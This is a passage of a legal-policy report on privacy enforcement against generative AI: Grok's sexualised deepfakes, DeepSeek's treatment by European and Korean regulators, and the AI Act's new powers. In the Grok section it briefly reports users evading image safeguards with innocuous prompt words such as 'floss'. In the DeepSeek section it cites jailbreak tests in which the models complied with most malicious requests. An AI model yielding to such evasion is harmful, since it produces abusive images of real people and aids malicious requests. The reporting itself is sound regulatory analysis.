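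Jansen argues that whether an invented statement is personal data depends on whether it reads as fact or fiction. If someone asks for a crime story with a neighbour as the villain, readers will not normally take the result as information about the neighbour. "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is a request for facts, and an answer with the right town and the right number of sons reads as factual, even if a general warning appears elsewhere on the screen.

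noyb therefore seems to have the better argument about the disclaimer. But it doesn't follow that every false sentence breaks the law, because Article 5 requires reasonable steps, not perfection. The hard part of the DPC's job will be deciding which steps are reasonable for a system that will always make some mistakes.

### Grok's images and what X changed

Grok could edit photographs as well as write text. From spring 2025, users of X could tag @Grok under a post and tell it to alter a picture, and the result appeared in the public thread. In July xAI introduced an image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. According to the fullest official account, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning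 X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), within days users were getting round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "floss" to obtain explicit images of real people.

Nobody knows exactly how many images there were. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January (around 11,000 an hour), including more than 23,000 of children. Press estimates were lower, at more than 6,000 an hour and 1.8 million in total. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined over 20,000 of Grok's images from the last week of December and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Canadian commissioner did not endorse any total, but noted that the companies had not denied that such images existed.

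| Date | Regulators | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | | Begin searching for the images and removing them |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January for an explanation | |
| 7 January | The ICO says it has asked both companies for urgent information | |
| 8 January | | Block sexualised deepfakes of real people through @Grok, and limit image generation there to paying subscribers |
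| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | | Extend the block to the Grok chatbot inside X and to Grok's own app and website |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner opens a case about the images | |
| 3 February | The ICO opens formal investigations | |
| 16 February | The DPC notifies X of an inquiry | |

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI, often to depict a real person. xAI introduced its first technical restrictions on deepfakes one day before the Ofcom deadline reported in RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. It extended the restrictions two days after Ofcom opened its investigation.

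The timing suggests that online safety law put more pressure on the companies than privacy law did. Ofcom could also threaten heavier penalties. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to make internet providers block a site. The ICO can fine a company up to 4% of its turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher.

But the dates don't prove that Ofcom caused the changes. The images caused a worldwide scandal, and Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, as European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* noted. The ICO had written to both companies, and the DPC had been in contact with X since the first press reports. Privacy regulators probably added to the pressure in January, but there is little sign that they were its main source.

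The restrictions only partly worked. X told the Canadian commissioner that the restrictions had cut Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but did not give the total. AI Forensics' samples suggest a steeper fall. By mid-January, close to 10% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, though this measure includes images that broke no rule. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 *Wired* still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected US politician on Grok's website. Guides to bypassing the safeguards were circulating openly.

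### Why making a picture counts as processing

Suppose someone posts a holiday photo of themselves on X and a stranger tells @Grok to undress the person in it. The photo is personal data because it shows an identifiable person. Collecting it with the stranger's instruction, using it to generate a new picture and publishing the result each count as processing. The new picture is also personal data, even though the body in it is invented, because it appears to show that person. The Canadian commissioner reasoned similarly under Canada's definition, "information about an identifiable individual". The same reasoning applies to the false story about Holmen.

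This theory is easier for regulators to apply because they don't need to establish whether the model itself contains personal data. The personal data is in the photo that the user submits with the request.

The companies argued that responsibility lay with the user who typed the instruction, who collected and used the photo for personal or artistic purposes that Canadian privacy law does not cover. The commissioner answered that X and xAI had built the tool, ran it commercially and collected both the photos and the instructions under their own privacy policies. A similar defence would be difficult in the EU. The GDPR exempts people's purely personal activities, but under its recitals the exemption does not extend to companies that provide the means for those activities. The DPC still has to decide how far X is responsible for what its users request.

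If the company is responsible, it needs a legal basis. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* explains that in December 2025 the Garante said deepfakes could require both an Article 6 legal basis and an Article 9 exception for special category data. For a sexualised picture, the only realistic exception is the explicit consent of the person shown.

Taken to its limit, the theory also covers a caricature for a colleague's birthday card, though an image can be covered by the law and still be legal. The Canadian commissioner confined the findings to sexualised deepfakes and required express consent for three reasons, none of which would apply to most birthday cards: such images are highly sensitive, people who post ordinary photos don't expect them, and they can do serious harm.

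In October 2025 the Garante had already issued an emergency order against Clothoff, an app built to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands, had to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Anyone could use the app, including children. It did not check whether the person in the photo had agreed, and it did not label the result as artificial.

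Clothoff was legally simpler than Grok, since stopping it deprived nobody of a legitimate image editor. Enforcement is difficult, though, because an offshore company with no assets in Italy loses little by ignoring an Italian fine. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna drew a similar lesson from the cases against the facial recognition company Clearview AI. In *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026), she says that enforcement abroad is "virtually impossible" without help from the company's local authorities.

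### Canada's findings

The Canadian commissioner published findings on 11 June 2026, less than five months after opening the case. The commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken the federal privacy law for companies by failing to obtain valid consent from the people shown and by using personal information for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate.

On the second point, the commissioner accepted that X and xAI had a genuine business interest in offering an image editor, but not one that could make sexualised deepfakes of real people without their consent. The companies could have built strong safeguards before launch, at comparable cost and with the same benefits for legitimate users. The commissioner conceded that checking everyone's consent might be impractical on a general-purpose platform but did not accept this as an excuse, so in practice a company that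 can't check consent has to prevent the images altogether.

The companies' own risk assessments were among the strongest evidence against them. X had assessed an earlier image model but did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, after the scandal. It then cited the events of December as evidence that its incident response worked, although the main technical restrictions had taken more than ten days to put in place. xAI had not assessed @Grok separately because it regarded the account as another way to reach existing features. But @Grok published its pictures in the thread, whereas pictures made on Grok's website were visible only to people with the link. xAI had also rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

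The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, saying that their new measures made a suspension unnecessary. xAI had by then improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and restricted image generation for people who didn't pay. The companies did agree to:

- develop a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new image tools;
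- pay for an independent audit of Grok's safeguards every year until they have resolved the problem;
- show that they look for sexualised deepfakes routinely, and not only after an incident;
- report every quarter, with statistics, on how well the safeguards work.

Under these commitments, regular figures and an outside audit would let someone check whether the safeguards work. X had previously given the commissioner a percentage without a total, and xAI had said it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made on its app and website. The commissioner can't compel the companies to keep their promises without going to court. In a news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the commissioner responded to the case by asking for the power to issue orders and impose fines. The complaint remained unresolved when the findings appeared.

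### The other privacy investigations

The DPC's inquiry concerns X's Irish company and images of people in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. According to the Data Protection Commission (2026), it covers the basic principles of data protection, the legal basis, data protection by design and whether X should have carried out an impact assessment. It is separate from the DPC's inquiry into Grok's training data. The Canadian findings on risk assessments could help the inquiry, because Articles 25 and 35 concern what a company did before launch. The DPC could find that X had prepared badly without settling who is responsible for each picture.

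The ICO is investigating how X's Irish company and xAI developed and deployed Grok. When it announced the investigations, it described making synthetic images of real people as high-risk processing that needs appropriate safeguards (ICO, 2026). In January 2026, Brazil's data protection authority, federal prosecutors and consumer agency jointly called on X to stop Grok from producing such images.

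In late February, 61 privacy authorities issued a joint statement through the Global Privacy Assembly. Some represent territories such as Guernsey and Hong Kong, so headlines that referred to "61 countries" slightly overstated the number. The authorities reminded companies, without naming any, that AI image generators must comply with privacy law, and expressed particular concern about children.

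The statement is not legally binding, and the authorities promised to share information only as far as their own laws allow. The United States, where xAI has its headquarters, has no federal privacy authority that could have signed it. Even so, the statement makes it harder for a company to argue that fake intimate images are only a content moderation problem, since authorities on several continents have said publicly that privacy law applies.

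### What privacy law added

Online safety law deals mainly with the spread of harmful material on a platform. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed and reduced that risk. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported that the case does not cover xAI and that the law limits Ofcom's power to investigate images created with a standalone chatbot. The ICO can investigate xAI as well as X, and can investigate the generation of images as well as their spread. This is probably privacy law's most important contribution, because a fake nude can harm someone even if its creator sends it only to the victim's employer.

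In October 2026, Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children in its investigation of X to concentrate on illegal content. It had identified that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving their age, in circumstances not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed this immediately. Ofcom has made no finding against X on either subject, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

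The European Commission opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had not decided it by early December. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had published three annual risk reports under that law without assessing Grok in any of them. One of the reports called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough connected to it.

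Criminal law can punish the people who request the images. Creating or requesting a non-consensual intimate image has been an offence in the UK since 6 February 2026, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026). The government also made this a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so platforms have to take particular care to prevent it, according to Wiggin's *Grok controversy*. In France, criminal investigators raided X's Paris offices.

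Criminal offences need precise definitions, and some of Grok's pictures may fall outside them. A fake picture of a colleague in a swimsuit may not count as an intimate image, but it is still personal data. Privacy law also lets a regulator examine the tool's design before anyone identifies the users who misused it.

Clubic reported that SpaceX, which became the parent company of X and xAI in February 2026, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing. That figure covers more than privacy law. No privacy authority has yet fined X or xAI over the images.

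## DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called R1, and within days its free chatbot overtook ChatGPT at the top of the US iPhone app chart. Italy's Garante banned the chatbot on 30 January. In South Korea, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads in February, and the app returned in April after several changes. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to block the app in Germany, and both refused.

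| | Italy | South Korea | Germany (Berlin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Ban on processing the data of people in Italy | Suspension of new downloads, then a list of corrections | Notice asking the app stores to block the app |
| Who had to obey | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, once it had accepted the corrections | Nobody |
| DeepSeek's response | Denied that EU law applied | Admitted neglecting Korean law and made changes | Refused the commissioner's earlier request |
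| Result | Ban apparently still in force | App back on 28 April 2025 | App still in both stores in January 2026 |

### Two days from question to ban

The Italian consumer group Altroconsumo complained to the Garante about DeepSeek in late January. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. In its press release *IA*, the Garante cited a possible risk to the data of millions of Italians. The companies had 20 days to answer, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, but they replied the next day.

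The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that imposed the ban, summarises DeepSeek's reply. The company said it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from both stores, but the website still worked in Italy. Although DeepSeek was limiting new registrations because of what it called "large-scale malicious attacks", existing users could log in.

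The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was "unquestionably" offering its service to people in Italy, which brings a foreign company under the GDPR. This was probably right, but the order gives little support for it. Under the GDPR's recitals, the fact that a website is accessible from the EU does not prove that its owner intends to serve people there. The Berlin commissioner later had better evidence, because DeepSeek's store listings had a German description and the app worked in German. DeepSeek's argument that it had never entered the Italian market was even weaker than the Garante's reasoning, because its app had been available in the Italian stores before it was removed.

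The Garante found that DeepSeek had:

- failed to cooperate, by leaving its main questions unanswered (Article 31);
- published a privacy policy only in English, without the required information or a clear legal basis for each use of data (Articles 6 and 12 to 14), which also made it hard for people to exercise their rights;
- stored users' data in China, contrary to the rules on security (Article 32);
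- named no representative in the EU (Article 27).

The Garante took nineteen months after banning ChatGPT to rule on any breach. With DeepSeek, it declared the processing unlawful in the ban itself, on the day it opened its investigation. It called the ban "definitive" but justified it as urgent and pending that investigation. DeepSeek had 60 days to challenge the ban in court and could have cited this contradiction, but no challenge is known.

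### Whether the Italian ban still stands

Italy's ban on DeepSeek almost certainly still stands. It has no end date, and Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question* confirmed that it was in force a year later. *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, a July 2026 Punto Informatico article on the Garante's annual report, lists the DeepSeek order among the authority's main AI measures and mentions no decision to lift it. ChatGPT returned after OpenAI met the Garante's conditions, but the Garante is not known to have set any for DeepSeek.

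The ban's effect is less clear. It binds DeepSeek, not internet providers, so the website becomes unavailable in Italy only if DeepSeek blocks Italian visitors. Some people would get around a block, as they did in 2023, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without its website.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer protection law, obtained binding commitments from DeepSeek about its chatbot's false outputs while the Garante's ban was in force. It has also obtained commitments from the French developer Mistral and from the chatbot service Nova AI.

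The commitments suggest that people in Italy could still use DeepSeek, because there would be little point in protecting them from the false answers of a chatbot they couldn't reach. If DeepSeek obeyed the Garante completely, it would have no Italian users left to benefit from what it promised the competition authority. Both results can be legally correct, because the two authorities apply different laws and neither can waive the other's. But DeepSeek was willing to negotiate with an Italian regulator, which suggests that it had not given up on the country.

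### South Korea's ten-week suspension

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. The PIPC had to send its first questions by email because the company had no representative in the country. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not considered Korean law when it launched worldwide. On 15 February it followed the PIPC's recommendation and withdrew the app from Korean app stores. People who already had the app could keep using it, so the measure was much milder than the Italian ban.

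The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, describe them in detail.

| What the PIPC found | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|
| It sent users' data to several companies in China and the United States without consent or disclosure, including the full text of prompts | Stopped sending prompts to one of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, on 10 April; had to delete what it had already sent |
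| It trained on users' prompts and gave them no way to refuse | Added an opt-out on 17 March |
| Its privacy policy left out required information, such as how and when it destroyed data | Submitted a Korean policy on 28 March |
| Its terms excluded children under 14, but it did not check anyone's age | Added an age check; had to delete any data it found from under-14s |
| Its systems had security weaknesses | Fixed them during the inspection |

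Volcano Engine belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. DeepSeek said that it used the firm for cloud services, security and improvements to the interface. The PIPC did not think these purposes required the text of people's questions. Even a user who had read the whole privacy policy would not have known that another company was receiving their conversations.

DeepSeek told the PIPC that its privacy policy also listed data it had never collected. The policy said the company collected "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which can help identify a person by how they type. South Korea's intelligence agency repeated this in a public warning, and the US state of Oregon cited it when it blocked DeepSeek on state systems. DeepSeek said it had drafted the passage before deciding what to collect.

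DeepSeek accepted the PIPC's recommendations, which made them legally binding. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April, 72 days after it had left. DeepSeek had to report on its compliance within 60 days, and the PIPC planned to inspect the company at least twice a year.

The PIPC wanted DeepSeek to have a legal basis for sending data abroad, make honest disclosures, and stop any data sharing it could not justify. DeepSeek could do this without rebuilding its service or keeping Korean users' data out of China. The European authorities objected mainly to the use of servers in China, which a new privacy policy could not have resolved.

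### Why DeepSeek cooperated in one country and not the other

Christakis and Raj describe DeepSeek's conduct as "selective engagement" and suggest three reasons for it. The PIPC had a reputation for tough enforcement, having ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data in a case about the payment service Kakao Pay. South Korean law makes foreign companies more accountable through a local representative. South Korea may also have been worth more to DeepSeek than any one European country.

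The Kakao Pay precedent is a plausible reason, because a model is worth more to an AI company than access to most national markets. The argument about representatives is weaker, because DeepSeek had already named its representative by late February 2025. The stricter rule that Christakis and Raj mention dates from April and applies to companies that already have a Korean business unit. Christakis and Raj give no figures on the value of the Korean market.

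The timing suggests that DeepSeek may also have learned from Italy that denying a regulator's authority was a mistake. It told the Garante on 29 January that EU law did not apply, and was banned the next day. It made its admission to the PIPC no earlier than 31 January. The PIPC also made cooperation easy, since it did not cut off existing users and told the company what to fix.

On 14 February 2025, DeepSeek added a section to its privacy policy for users in Europe, with a legal basis for each purpose of data processing and a fuller list of their rights. Christakis and Raj wrote that Europeans still had no clear way to refuse training on their prompts, but Christakis's other article quotes the current policy as giving users a right to opt out and mentions a setting for it. Christakis points out that authorities cannot easily check whether DeepSeek acts on opt-out requests.

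### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Several German state authorities began a coordinated investigation of DeepSeek in February 2025. On 6 May the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked the company to meet the GDPR's conditions for transferring data to China, stop the transfers, or withdraw its app from the German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these. *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* (Matussek, 2025) reports that Kamp could have fined the company but decided not to because she could not have enforced the fine in China.

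Kamp turned to the companies that distribute the app. On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) announced that she had reported DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The procedure works as follows:

1. Anyone can notify a hosting service, which includes an app store, of content they consider illegal. They must say where it is and explain why it breaks the law.
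2. The service must decide promptly, carefully and objectively what to do, and tell the sender its decision and how to contest it.
3. If the service leaves the content up, it may lose its protection from liability. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but a notice counts as knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

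A regulator's notice has no more formal force than a private person's. Its effect depends on whether the host worries about the third step.

In August, Google said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not yet replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025). The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, records that both companies refused to remove it. She planned to use the stores' internal complaint procedures under Article 20 and, if that failed, possibly a dispute settlement body under Article 21. Such a body can't impose a binding solution, so the app might stay in the stores even if it sided with her. No outcome is known.

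Christakis thinks Kamp chose the wrong instrument. As the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises the argument, a non-binding notice leaves Apple and Google to judge a complicated privacy dispute, and an app could be "illegal" in one EU country and acceptable in another. Christakis would keep ordinary GDPR enforcement for companies that cooperate or have an EU office. For the rest, authorities could as a last resort issue a formal order under Article 9 of the DSA, which would be binding and open to appeal.

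The objection to app stores judging whether apps are lawful is fair, though they already decide whether apps infringe copyright or defraud people. The proposed alternative is an order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act. Article 9 sets out what such an order must contain, but an authority's power to issue one must come from another law. The GDPR's corrective powers are aimed at companies that process the data for themselves or for someone else, and Apple and Google do neither with what people type into DeepSeek. A German authority would probably need a basis in national law.

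Kamp might have had more success if she had first formally banned DeepSeek, as in Italy. DeepSeek could then have challenged the ban in court, and if it had not, the app stores would have received a final decision instead of a regulator's opinion. A ban would not have forced the stores to act either, but it would have made it much harder for them to say the illegality was unclear.

### Whether sending data to DeepSeek is a "transfer"

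There was real doubt about whether DeepSeek had broken the law. Kamp accused it of breaching Article 46 of the GDPR, part of the Chapter V rules on transferring personal data outside the EU. A company may transfer data to a country if the European Commission has formally recognised that country's level of data protection. The Commission has not done this for China, so a company normally needs safeguards, such as contractual clauses, that give people equivalent protection in practice. Kamp was not convinced that any safeguards could do this in DeepSeek's case, given the Chinese authorities' extensive rights of access and the lack of effective remedies for users.

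Christakis replies that there may have been no transfer at all. In its Guidelines 05/2021, the EDPB set three conditions, all of which must be met:

- the company sending the data is subject to the GDPR for that processing;
- it discloses the data to another company, which acts either on its own account or on the sender's behalf;
- the recipient is outside the EU.

When someone in Munich types a question into DeepSeek's app, the question goes straight to the company's servers in China. The user is a private individual and DeepSeek collects the question directly, so no company has disclosed the data to another. In its guidelines, the EDPB gives a similar example and concludes that Chapter V of the GDPR does not apply. If a Munich travel agency pasted its customers' details into the same app, it would be making a transfer and would have to justify it.

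This is a good argument about the data users send to DeepSeek, but Kamp also objected that DeepSeek passed that data on to Chinese processors, which are companies that handle data on its behalf. That looks like a transfer under the EDPB's own test, because DeepSeek is subject to the GDPR when it serves people in Germany, and the processors are separate companies in China. In South Korea, the PIPC found that DeepSeek had been sending prompts to Volcano Engine, which makes Kamp's objection more plausible.

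In her public statements, Kamp does not name the processors or explain what they did with German users' data. Her case would largely fail if DeepSeek stored everything on its own machines, but if it relied on outside cloud companies, she was probably right, although for a narrower reason than "the data go to China". An app store could hardly have determined whether she was right without a detailed legal examination, which is a strong reason to think the notice did not make the stores liable.

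The Garante avoided the problem by relying on Article 32, which requires security appropriate to the risk and applies however the data reach China. But Article 32 fits the case less well, because the main fear is that the Chinese state will lawfully demand the data, not that someone will steal them. Under the GDPR, a breach of Article 32 also carries a lower maximum fine than a breach of the transfer rules.

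If Christakis is right, the rules favour companies with no establishment in the EU. The DPC fined TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China, which counted as a transfer because TikTok has an Irish company. Chapter V would not apply to a company that collects the same data directly from Beijing, though the rest of the GDPR would.

### The late representative

DeepSeek's failure to name an EU representative was a simpler breach. Luxembourg's authority warned in February 2025 that without one it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights. The Garante had listed the same failing in its ban. DeepSeek appointed a representative only after the Greek authority ordered it to in an interim ruling on 21 May. On 28 May it told the authority that it had chosen Prighter, a firm in Vienna, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day.

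Christakis and Raj conclude that authorities get faster results from narrow demands with a clear remedy, and DeepSeek's appointment of Prighter a week after the ruling supports this. But the demand was also easy to meet. Prighter is not liable for DeepSeek's breaches, so an authority can't collect a fine for them from Prighter. Prighter had been in place for a month when Kamp concluded that she had to go to the app stores.

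In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the US company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 for failings that included naming its representative late. It has not announced a fine against DeepSeek. A US company with investors and business partners in Europe has more reason to pay a fine than DeepSeek does.

### What the other authorities could do

On 12 February 2025 the EDPB widened its ChatGPT taskforce to cover AI enforcement in general, and called for a team that could respond quickly to urgent cases. The team was meant to help especially with companies that have no EU establishment. Christakis and Raj see this as a lesson in the value of a fast, coordinated response. But the only fast measure in Europe was Italy's, which the Garante had taken alone thirteen days earlier. The taskforce has produced no known joint action against DeepSeek.

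Christakis writes of investigations in 13 European jurisdictions, but the study lists only complaints from consumer organisations for Spain and Portugal, and only public warnings for Luxembourg and Lithuania. Ireland's DPC sent questions on 29 January 2025, and nothing is known about what followed.

Several authorities addressed the public directly. Luxembourg's told people never to enter personal or confidential data, and Poland's recommended "extreme caution". The chair of the Dutch authority warned that people who upload documents about others may be sending those people's data to China without their knowledge. This advice is useful to those who read it but does nothing for the people in the documents, who did not choose to use DeepSeek and have no way of knowing that somebody else did.

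An authority's formal powers are much weaker against a company with no office, staff or assets in the EU. The authority can't easily collect a fine, and a ban depends on the company's willingness to block its own users. The authority can threaten the company's reputation and access to paying customers, but this works only if the company values them. If DeepSeek opened a European office, authorities could act against that office, but under the Rome court's reasoning on OpenAI, the move could also end their pending cases.

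### Why few people in the West use DeepSeek

Christakis and Raj conclude that this regulatory activity at least partly held DeepSeek back in the West but failed to do so elsewhere. Downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. Microsoft's researchers estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe, while use in North America and Europe stayed low.

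The 960% figure is weak evidence of whether the privacy authorities' measures worked. It comes from an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and measures the growth in downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Downloads rose to 10.6 times their earlier level, which dated from when few people had heard of the company. The authorities were acting against the chatbot, and none of their measures stopped developers from downloading the models, so the figure would probably have been much the same even if every measure had worked perfectly.

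The market shares measure use, but they are a competitor's estimates, and Christakis and Raj give none for any Western country. The pattern also has an obvious explanation unrelated to privacy law. DeepSeek did best where American chatbots are unavailable, restricted or too expensive. In some regions it also comes preinstalled on Chinese phones. In the West it had to compete with ChatGPT and other established services that were also free to try.

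DeepSeek's share was also low in the United States, which has no authority like the Garante, and this is the best reason to doubt that privacy enforcement was the main cause. American officials did act, but over national security. The US Navy banned DeepSeek on 24 January 2025, before any European privacy authority had asked a question, and the Pentagon, NASA and several states soon followed. *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek* (Kitson, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered the removal of DeepSeek from all federal government hardware, including other companies' applications built on its technology.

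Businesses also had security reasons to avoid DeepSeek. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public, with over a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys. When CAISI later tested models with 17 well-known techniques for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's models complied with 94% to 100% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for the US models. Microsoft banned its staff from using the chatbot, and Toyota and several other large Japanese companies did the same.

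Privacy authorities probably contributed, since their warnings made the news and a company's lawyers would notice that a European regulator had declared the service unlawful. But Italy was the only EU country that had banned the chatbot for the general public, and Germans could download it throughout.

Italy would be a good place to test the effect of a ban, because its neighbours did not ban DeepSeek. Researchers could compare how many Italians and Spaniards used DeepSeek before and after 30 January 2025, much as economists compared programmers during the ChatGPT ban. If use in Italy fell well below use in Spain, the Garante could claim that the ban had an effect. If use changed similarly in both countries, Europeans were probably avoiding DeepSeek, or preferring ChatGPT, for reasons other than the ban.

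## Data protection law compared with dedicated AI law

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose AI models and order them to take a model off the EU market. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. The Act leaves the GDPR in place, so a company such as OpenAI has to comply with both. The GDPR applies when a company handles information about people, whereas the AI Act's rules on models apply because of what a model can do, even if it contains no personal data.

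The Commission gained these powers more than three years after Italy blocked ChatGPT. It has used them to ask questions, but so far it is not known to have imposed any restriction or fine under the model rules. EU legislators are negotiating changes to the GDPR that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

### The powers side by side

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Its developer takes on duties when it places the model on the EU market. Further duties apply if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others.

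| | GDPR | AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Processing personal data | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Who enforces it | National data protection authorities, usually under one lead authority | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| What the law demands before release | A written risk assessment if the processing is likely to be high-risk, and consultation of the authority if the risk stays high | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity |
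| Whether the regulator can withdraw a model | It can ban the processing, which stops the service; it can probably order a model's deletion, but has not tried this on generative AI | It can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | €15 million or 3%, whichever is greater |
| What individuals can do | Demand access, correction or erasure, object, complain and claim compensation | Complain to the AI Office |

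The maximum fines are fairly similar. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face up to €400 million under the GDPR and up to €300 million under the model rules.

The more important difference is what triggers each law. If a small company adapts an existing model into a companion chatbot, the GDPR applies in full from the first conversation, while most of the AI Act's model rules bind the developer of the original model. If a large developer trains a model on text from which it has removed every personal detail, a privacy authority could do little about the model itself, but the AI Office could still demand tests of whether the model helps people build weapons.

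Neither law requires a licence before launch. But the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic risk threshold, and the developer may learn this before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. This is doubtful because Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

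The AI Act does not solve the enforcement problem that privacy authorities had with DeepSeek either. The AI Office can order a Chinese developer to withdraw a model, but if the developer has no staff or assets in the EU, collecting a fine is as hard for the AI Office as for Berlin's data protection authority.

### The AI Act's timetable after the 2026 changes

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed some of the later dates. Most rules on high-risk AI systems would otherwise have begun to apply six days later. These systems are used for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications, or are built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The table combines the new dates, from Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*,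 with those that stayed the same.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
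| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules on high-risk systems for sensitive uses (postponed from August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules on high-risk AI in regulated products (postponed from August 2027) |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

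The new ban on intimate images took effect almost a year after X users began telling Grok to undress people. It covers systems meant to produce such images and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce them because the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. An image editor with weak safeguards could therefore be banned even if its maker never intended this use. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover, well above the GDPR's.

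But the ban covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Some of Grok's pictures would fall outside it, and privacy law may still be the best way to deal with those.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their testing and safety duties. Mätzler, a founder of the Vienna firm Prighter, which DeepSeek appointed as its representative, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

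*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than thirty developers. Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency. The second group was aimed especially at developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. A developer that gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover.

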